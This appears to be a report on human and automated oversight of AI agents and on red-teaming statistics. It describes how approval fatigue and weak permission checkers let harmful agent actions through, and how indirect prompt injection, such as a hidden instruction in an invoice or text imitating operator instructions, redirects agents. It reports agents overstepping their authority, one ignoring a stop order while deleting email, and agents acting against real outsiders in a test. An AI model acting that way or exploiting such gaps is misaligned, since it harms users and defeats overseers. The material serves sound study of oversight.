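Approval habits also change over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, though experienced users may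 instead set harder tasks that need more correction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers rarely monitored their agents in real time and relied more on checking the results.

People also seem to supervise complex work less closely. Among tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every one takes more time in total.

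Agent developers have responded by automating the approvals. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code offer similar modes. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

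### When asking more often makes oversight worse

If attention runs out, an agency that demands more approvals may end up stopping fewer harmful actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a mathematical model. The work is a simulation, and no human reviewers took part. The chance that the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max( 0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C) )

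where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous, which a language model had scored for risk. When all 125 went to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When only the riskiest 64% went to the reviewer, 42% got through. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best share to send was the riskiest 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when all 125 were sent.

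Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The result therefore can't establish that real reviewers behave this way, or that any particular agency asks too often.

In a hypothetical case, a port's agent takes 400 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. A reviewer who checks all 400 in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and catches 30% of the harmful ones. If a filter instead forwards only 20 actions, with an 80% chance of forwarding each harmful one, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each and catches 90% of the harmful actions that get through the filter.

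| Arrangement | Harmful actions the reviewer sees per day | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees all 400 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Filter forwards 20, with an 80% chance for each harmful action | 1.6 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| Filter forwards 20, with a 20% chance for each harmful action | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.64 |

With the good filter, the reviewer answers 95% fewer requests and catches more than twice as many harmful actions. The last row shows what could happen if a smuggler learned what the filter looks for. The filter is an improvement only if it forwards more than a third of the harmful actions (0.30 ÷ 0.90). The port would have to measure that share separately, because nobody reviews the other 380 actions.

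The 90% figure is optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught 17% when fresh and 5% after many prompts. At those rates, the reviewer would make 0.27 catches a day with the good filter and little more than 0.1 when asked about everything. Filtering would still help, but most of the harm would get past the reviewer either way.

Asking people for approval less often may not help when there are few requests to begin with. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group approved or denied all 18. Another reviewed only the 10 that a model had forwarded, including all 7 that overstepped. The first group blocked 59.6% of these 7 on average and the second 53.9%, so seeing fewer requests didn't make people visibly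 more careful. Eighteen requests were perhaps too few to tire anyone. Some of the 7 were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved.

An adversary can also exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones. If the system asks for approval of 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it asks for approval of 26%, the attack fails until the attacker supplies about 100. A smuggler could do the same at the port by filing dozens of odd but legal declarations on the day of the smuggled shipment.

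### The irony of automation

Reviewers can recover from fatigue overnight, but they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine parts of a job and expect the operator to take over when something goes wrong. But an operator who no longer does the routine work gets out of practice and loses track of what the system is doing. As the automation improves, the operator steps in less often, but in harder cases and with less preparation.

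Medicine provides some direct evidence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

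Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, but many had trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without the map display. Reviewing an agent depends mostly on skills like these last two, because an officer has to notice when a record looks wrong and remember what the agent has already done.

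Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision needs. They add that this erosion could in turn affect the agents. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

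Studies of people overseeing agents give clearer evidence of poor checking than of declining skill. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) kept checking the agent's work, but they missed hidden defects because they hadn't run the particular checks that could reveal them. They were about equally confident on every task, although they detected defects much more often on some than on others. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface designed to help people review long records of agents' actions made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Measuring a loss of skill would require testing the same reviewers repeatedly over months of work with agents, for instance with planted errors.

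### Asking at better moments

Instead of approving each step, a reviewer can approve the agent's plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch danger. A plan does let the reviewer see the whole sequence of steps at once.

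However, the agent may not follow the plan. In the invoice example, the agent could have presented a good plan before it read the supplier's note. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their final reports resembled the plans instead of the work they had done. A supervisor who approves the plan and later reads the report could therefore find that the two agree, even though the log shows that the agent did something else.

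Asking only before irreversible actions would save much more attention. Anthropic estimates, based on Claude's judgments, that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. At that rate, the port's agent would ask about three times a day. But some reversible actions do lasting harm. A traveller stopped by a mistaken travel ban will still have missed the flight, even if an officer can lift the ban in seconds. It can also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Releasing a hold on a container looks easy to undo in the database, but it isn't once a lorry has driven the container away. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends steering agents towards drafts and trial runs, which give people more time to catch mistakes.

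Interrupting an agent works only if someone is watching and the agent stops when told. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Groups of agents are even harder to interrupt. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. The port's script could also release every hold too quickly for an officer to intervene.

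Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Only practice directly addresses lost skill. Rotation can reduce fatigue, but using it instead of filtering would require many more reviewers. If each reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests, as in one version of Turan's model, the port would need 16 reviewers a day to check all 400 actions at full attention, but only one to check the 20 that the filter forwards.

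### Letting another model decide

A model doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a command.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is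 arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include much security work.

Yang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. During the tasks, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones. The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete.

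| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's experiment because the two tests used different kinds of action. Anthropic planted commands that were clearly dangerous. Yang and colleagues mostly tested ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, which a checker could recognise as wrong only with a rule that nobody had given it. It is debatable whether those approvals were the checker's mistakes. The port's officer knows without being told that the police holds are off limits, which gives human review an advantage, provided the prompt shows which holds the script will release.

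Using stronger models from the same companies as checkers didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of checking and the software treats a refusal as a block. Extra information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall when the limits were unstated. When the limits were stated, the same information cut misses from 9% to 1% in a common test of several models. The agents also behaved better with the limits stated, proposing no actions outside them in 384 new runs.

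People tend not to set firm limits when software lets them, though. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions the software asked them about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of out-of-scope actions, fewer than the people who had approved or denied each action individually. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

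The port could write the limits itself instead of leaving them to each officer. If a standing instruction allowed the release of only those holds that the officer's own team had placed, any human or machine checker could compare the script with that instruction.

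## Red-teaming: what a success proves and what a clean result does not

Explanations and approvals concern decisions that a system has already made or proposed. Red-teamers instead try to provoke a bad decision before an adversary does.

Red-teaming takes its name from war games that go back to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game with red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces the idea from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations and to the National Security Agency, which in the 1980s set up red teams to assess the security of classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon created red teams with the broader job of challenging the assumptions behind a plan. The paper argues that AI developers have neglected this job and concentrated on breaking individual models. At the port, a red team with that job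 would ask whether the model should rely on shippers' own declarations at all.

### From threat model to retest

Testers start with a threat model, which describes what the expected attackers want, know and can reach, and how many attempts they can make. At the port, a smuggler sees only whether officers open his container, and he loses the cargo if they do. He can learn what the model flags by shipping legal goods with the same packaging and paperwork, paying only for the freight. This can give him more attempts than the risk of losing his cargo would suggest. If the testers assume three attempts when he can make fifty, they will make the model look safer than it is.

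Testers also need to know whether they can only send inputs and read the results, or can also see the model's scores, reasoning traces or weights. More access usually makes sense because an attacker may have years to find weaknesses that testers have only weeks to look for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and disable its other safeguards. CSET suggests also testing the model without its safeguards to show how much they add.

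Attacks fall into a few broad categories. A jailbreak gets a model to give help it is supposed to refuse, and a universal jailbreak does so across a wide range of requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers can also disguise an input so that a classifier mislabels it, corrupt training data, or extract secrets from a model.

People can devise the attacks, or software can generate them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared the two. The researchers collected 67 known techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and had software draw 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then chose another 500. In July 2026 they tested all 1,500 on four leading models, using harmful requests in five fields, such as biological weapons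 and cyberattacks. To save money, they first ran every attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it succeeded on fewer than four. They ran the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
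|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Automation let the team test far more attacks than a person could type, but the expert's choices were 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Microsoft's red team similarly found in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025) that automation helps testers cover more risks, while people remain essential for deciding what to test and whether a result is harmful. It also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones.

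Someone then has to grade the results, preferably by rules the team wrote before it started. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI does this. Graders score how harmful a request is before they read the model's response, because a dangerous answer makes the same question look more malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. For example, if the model writes a working scanner for software flaws, the finding is rated medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target.

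The last stage is to fix the weakness and test again. If engineers block the exact wording of an attack, the same idea may still work in other words. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the well-known versions. Retesting therefore needs both old and new attacks, as well as harmless requests, since an overly broad fix can stop the system from doing its job.

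### What a success proves

A recorded success proves that this version of the system, under these conditions, can fail in this way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof", which needs no success rate. The record should include the version, its settings, the full input and output, and the number of attempts. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell a failure that happens every time from one that happened once in 10,000 tries.

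One demonstrated weakness can have large consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, once Anthropic had addressed the problem.

A jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't establish how much harm would follow. Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale based on those security teams use for software flaws. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the scale rates how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and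 how easy it is to use. Whether the response would help an attacker needs a separate check, because a model may comply with a harmful request but give wrong instructions. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The weakness may also lie outside the model. Microsoft's team describes a video-processing product that attackers could exploit through an outdated software component. Testers who examined only the language model would have missed it, and according to CSET, most exercises examine models in isolation. Other checks may also catch what the model misses. At the port, a dog on the quay might find a package that testers got past the model.

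### When two success rates are comparable

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets that fail within a fixed number of attempts. These can be very different numbers for the same system. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The testing company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, each a single message, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists success rates for 24 models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Applying the formula to these rates gives the following chances of at least one success.

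| Rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% (all attempts) | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A vendor could truthfully describe the first model as failing 0.3% of the time or 95% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models is also very large at 10 attempts but almost disappears at 1,000. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk about an earlier contest on the same platform, reports that about one chat in 25 led to a violation, yet participants broke every agent.

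Chouldechova and colleagues found this fault in a published comparison. One attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first got credit if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. When they asked an older model, Llama 2, the harmful questions 50 times each without a jailbreak, the grader counted at least one response as harmful for 83% of the questions.

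Real attempts aren't independent, so the table is only a guide. Nearly three-quarters of Gray Swan's participants never succeeded, while the 1,179 who did averaged 133 successes each. A skilled attacker would do better than the table suggests, and a novice would do worse.

Some requests are also more likely to succeed than others. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing on every request, while another always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest. Attacks on both succeed 1% of the time on average. But after 300 attempts at each request, an attacker will have succeeded on about 95% of requests with the first model and 1% with the second. Real models seem to fall between the two. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 variations of each harmful request. GPT-4o eventually gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet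 to 78%. The success rate rose smoothly enough with the number of attempts that they could predict results for large numbers of attempts from smaller ones.

Two attack success rates also can't be compared if the attackers had different access. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models for Cisco, both with single messages and with conversations that kept up the pressure over several messages. The two tests ranked the models differently, so an agency looking for the "safest" model could have chosen a different one depending on which test it read.

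Grading errors distort the rates as well. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and F is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes mostly one kind of mistake on the first system and mostly the other kind on the second.

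In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against human judgments on 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates applied equally to every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks could therefore be considerably higher than the published counts.

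The requests may be badly chosen, so that a model can answer one without failing in any way that matters. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known set of 160 "harmful" questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

A system can also get a perfect score by refusing everything. A cargo model that flagged every container would never miss contraband but would be useless to the port. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

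An agency can compare models fairly by using figures from a single test with fixed rules. On Gray Swan's test of requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance that one attempt would succeed was 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. The figures for biological weapons were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% comes from the contest, so comparing it with Astra's 1.4% doesn't show that Terra is safer.

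### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose the port's testers hide packages in 300 randomly chosen containers and the model flags all of them. If the model's true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^300. For a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. A higher rate would have made a clean run even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For n clean trials, the bound is

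p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test hasn't ruled out 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The two 95% figures match because each is the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts at a 1% rate. A clean run is little reassurance against an attacker who can try as often as the testers did. In ordinary use, a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures in a million decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

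Even the 1% bound assumes that the 300 trials were independent. If the testers tried ten variations of each of 30 ideas, and the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, they have in effect run only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. Grading errors also raise the bound. If the grader misses 23.6% of real failures, 300 apparently clean trials count as about 229, and the bound is 1.3%. And if the testers find a failure, fix it and rerun the same 300 trials, they learn only that the fix works on those trials. To bound the failure rate of the fixed system, they would have to start the count again with new trials.

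None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5, so by the rule of three, the share of such attacks that would count as universal is probably below 0.3%. This bound is approximate because the team spread its sample evenly over 23 basic strategies. The techniques combine into more than 100 million attacks, so 0.3% would still be more than 300,000 of them. The expert's 500 attacks don't tighten the bound, because they weren't a random sample.

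FAR.AI also reports the results as costs. With its toolkit, an attacker would spend about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models it couldn't break, it estimates that an attacker would probably need more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists at all. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the $14,000 figure a floor and "not a certificate of safety".

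### Attackers who choose their inputs

The rule of three covers only inputs like those the testers used, and an attacker can choose others. Suppose smugglers could disguise a package in a million ways, and 100 of these always fool the port's model while the rest never do. Three hundred random tests would have a 97% chance of finding none of the 100. The rule's upper bound of 1% would be correct, since the true failure rate is 0.01%. But a smuggler who finds one of the 100 disguises can use it on every shipment and fool the model every time.

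More random tests would help a little, but the testers would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 disguises. A smuggler might need far fewer if he learns from each attempt, for instance by noticing that heavier packaging gets flagged less often.

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method in response. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, from institutions including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against such attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The designers of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero for the attacks they tried. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Human participants in a contest with over 500 entrants also got past every defence they faced.

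In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences for image classifiers, and fully broke six and partly broke a seventh. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. The designers had tested their defences against attacks developed for other systems, and a defence can stop all of those and still be easy to break.

The 90% figure doesn't apply directly to the best commercial models, because most of the twelve defences were research prototypes and a commercial product usually combines several layers of defence. But it shows that a low success rate is weak evidence unless the testers tried seriously to adapt their attacks to the defence. FAR.AI's test deliberately left out adaptive methods, and Timm and colleagues give this as one reason why passing it doesn't make a model secure.

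Public contests are one way to get adaptive attackers. The US government's AI evaluators at NIST helped analyse a Gray Swan contest and found that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An agency that tests a strong model with attacks developed against weak ones will therefore probably get a clean result whether or not the model is secure. The port could run a smaller contest by paying former customs brokers for every package they get past the model.

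### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers want to know about failures that happen once in a million uses without running three million tests. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model gives every possible output some probability, so researchers can estimate the chance that a test query will produce a harmful output, even if that chance is one in a million and they never see the output. They then measure how the highest of these chances rises as they test more queries, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries.

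Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁵ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If it keeps falling by a sixth with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of a million will have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁹, or roughly 1 in 800. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 tests would then expect users to find a query that fails far more often than any of those tested.

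Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. In one set of experiments, 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For risks this small, accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to decide whether a model needs another safeguard.

The method still assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it can predict what will happen with a million ordinary users but not when one of them invents a new kind of attack. For the port, a forecast could cover ordinary traders with odd but honest paperwork much better than it could cover smugglers. The method also needs a clear definition of the harmful output in advance.

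### Security theatre or a higher price

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Michael Feffer and colleagues applied the term to AI red-teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They reviewed recent exercises and the research literature, and found little agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, what access they should have, or what developers should do with the results. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may use it well in private, but argue that offering it as the answer to every AI risk comes close to security theater.

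*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the related criticism that an exercise is "performative" unless someone tracks the problems it finds, fixes them and verifies the fixes. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened, because companies publish little about their tests. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report of a weakness can help attackers. But without more detail, readers who are told "we red-teamed the system" can't tell how long the testing lasted, how many people did it or how skilled they were.

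Red-teaming can measure how much effort an attack takes. AISI tested whether two leading models, released six months apart, could be made to help with biological weapons. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak. For the later one, experts had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. AISI attributes the increase to the extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added and to their greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

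It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from red-teaming, since the companies changed several things at once and AISI gives this comparison for only two models. But it didn't come simply from models getting smarter. In data from an earlier contest, AISI found that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put into building and testing defences.

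AISI had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. Progress was also much slower outside biological misuse and in models whose weights anyone can download. Both facts fit the view of Microsoft's team, taken from cybersecurity, that no system is ever completely secure and that defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

Anthropic's tests of one set of safeguards show how a clean result and a later failure can both be informative. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, describes the safeguards. In a first exercise, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive version, which cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated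 test with 10,000 prompts. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

People broke the safeguards within a week, but doing so took an estimated 3,700 hours of combined effort. The effort estimate is more useful than the one-week figure to an agency that wants to know which adversaries the safeguards would stop. The earlier 3,000 hours are much weaker evidence about the public version than they seem, because the company had changed the system in between.

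Making attacks harder protects people only if attackers can't easily go elsewhere. In a test of 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts by Oathout and colleagues, the two best models gave harmful help less than 1% of the time, while the worst, an open-weight model, did so 44% of the time. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the worst model. Although a smuggler can't choose which model screens his container, he can ship through another port.

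Hours of expert time may also become a less reliable measure of how hard an attack is as AI takes over more of the work. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber challenges. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, a year later, two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Breaking into a network is a different skill from getting past a model's safeguards, but a test that takes a person seven hours may take an attacker with many AI agents much less time.

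It is therefore fair to call red-teaming theatre when an agency can't say which attackers it had in mind, how many attempts the testers made, what they broke and whether the fix survived new attacks. An agency that can say these things can compare the effort the easiest known attack takes with what an attacker stands to gain. Needing seven hours of expert work would stop most people who act on impulse, but not an intelligence service or a smuggler with several million dollars' worth of cocaine in one container.

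## Red-teaming autonomous agents

Someone tests the port's cargo model by hiding a package in a container and reading the score. The port's agent takes much longer to test because it reads shippers' emails, looks up companies and releases holds, and any of several hundred steps may go wrong.

### What changes when the system acts

Small risks add up over a long run. If every step had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, about 2% of 20-step runs would contain an error, compared with 63% of 1,000-step runs. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent that has spent hours failing to finish a job by permitted means may be more likely to try forbidden ones. A short test would end before that point. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-release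 tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

Attackers can target an autonomous agent through the material it reads as well as by talking to it. For example, a smuggler who knows that a port's agent opens attachments can hide an instruction to release his container in white text on an invoice. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. Testers therefore have to plant hostile text in everything the agent reads, including web pages, database entries and messages from other agents.

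The harm from the hidden instruction depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only draft recommendations, the instruction produces a bad draft, which an officer may catch. If it can release holds, the same instruction gets the container released. A test with read-only access would find the weakness but not show how much damage it could do. Testers should also check what changed in the customs database instead of relying on the agent's closing report.

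### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes what was then the largest public red-teaming contest. For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 anonymous models. The agents worked in 44 invented settings with simulated tools. One agent was a medical clerk that had access to 100 patients' records but was allowed to retrieve only the current user's. Another sold insulin, which by law could cost no more than $35 a vial, and attackers had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each. AI judges ruled on each attempt, and human experts reviewed appeals.

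About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded, and together they produced every type of violation the organisers had set as a target. Hidden instructions worked far better than direct requests.

| Type of violation | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

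These rates are shares of sessions, and a session can contain several attempts, which probably explains why they exceed 3.4%. Some settings also seem to have been designed for one kind of attack, so counting by session may not explain the whole gap. But the largest difference is in prohibited actions, which matter most for an agent with real permissions.

Many successful attacks were simple. Some imitated the format of the operator's instructions, and others imitated the model's reasoning so that the agent seemed to have already considered and approved the request. Such methods got an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models, to buy a gun for a user even though it had been told the user was 14.

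Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attempt produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them for most models. Because the attacks had already worked, these figures apply to an attacker who can reuse other people's successful attacks, not to a beginner.

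Models have improved since. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a set of strong prompt injections from Gray Swan, which had run the contest. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63.0% of the time. If attempts were independent and all targets equally hard, the last two figures would be 38% and over 99%, so some targets must be much harder than others, and an agency would want to know which of its own tasks are easy to attack.

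### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents under test acted against people and organisations outside the test, although nobody had attacked or tricked the agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had set seven models a cyber exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

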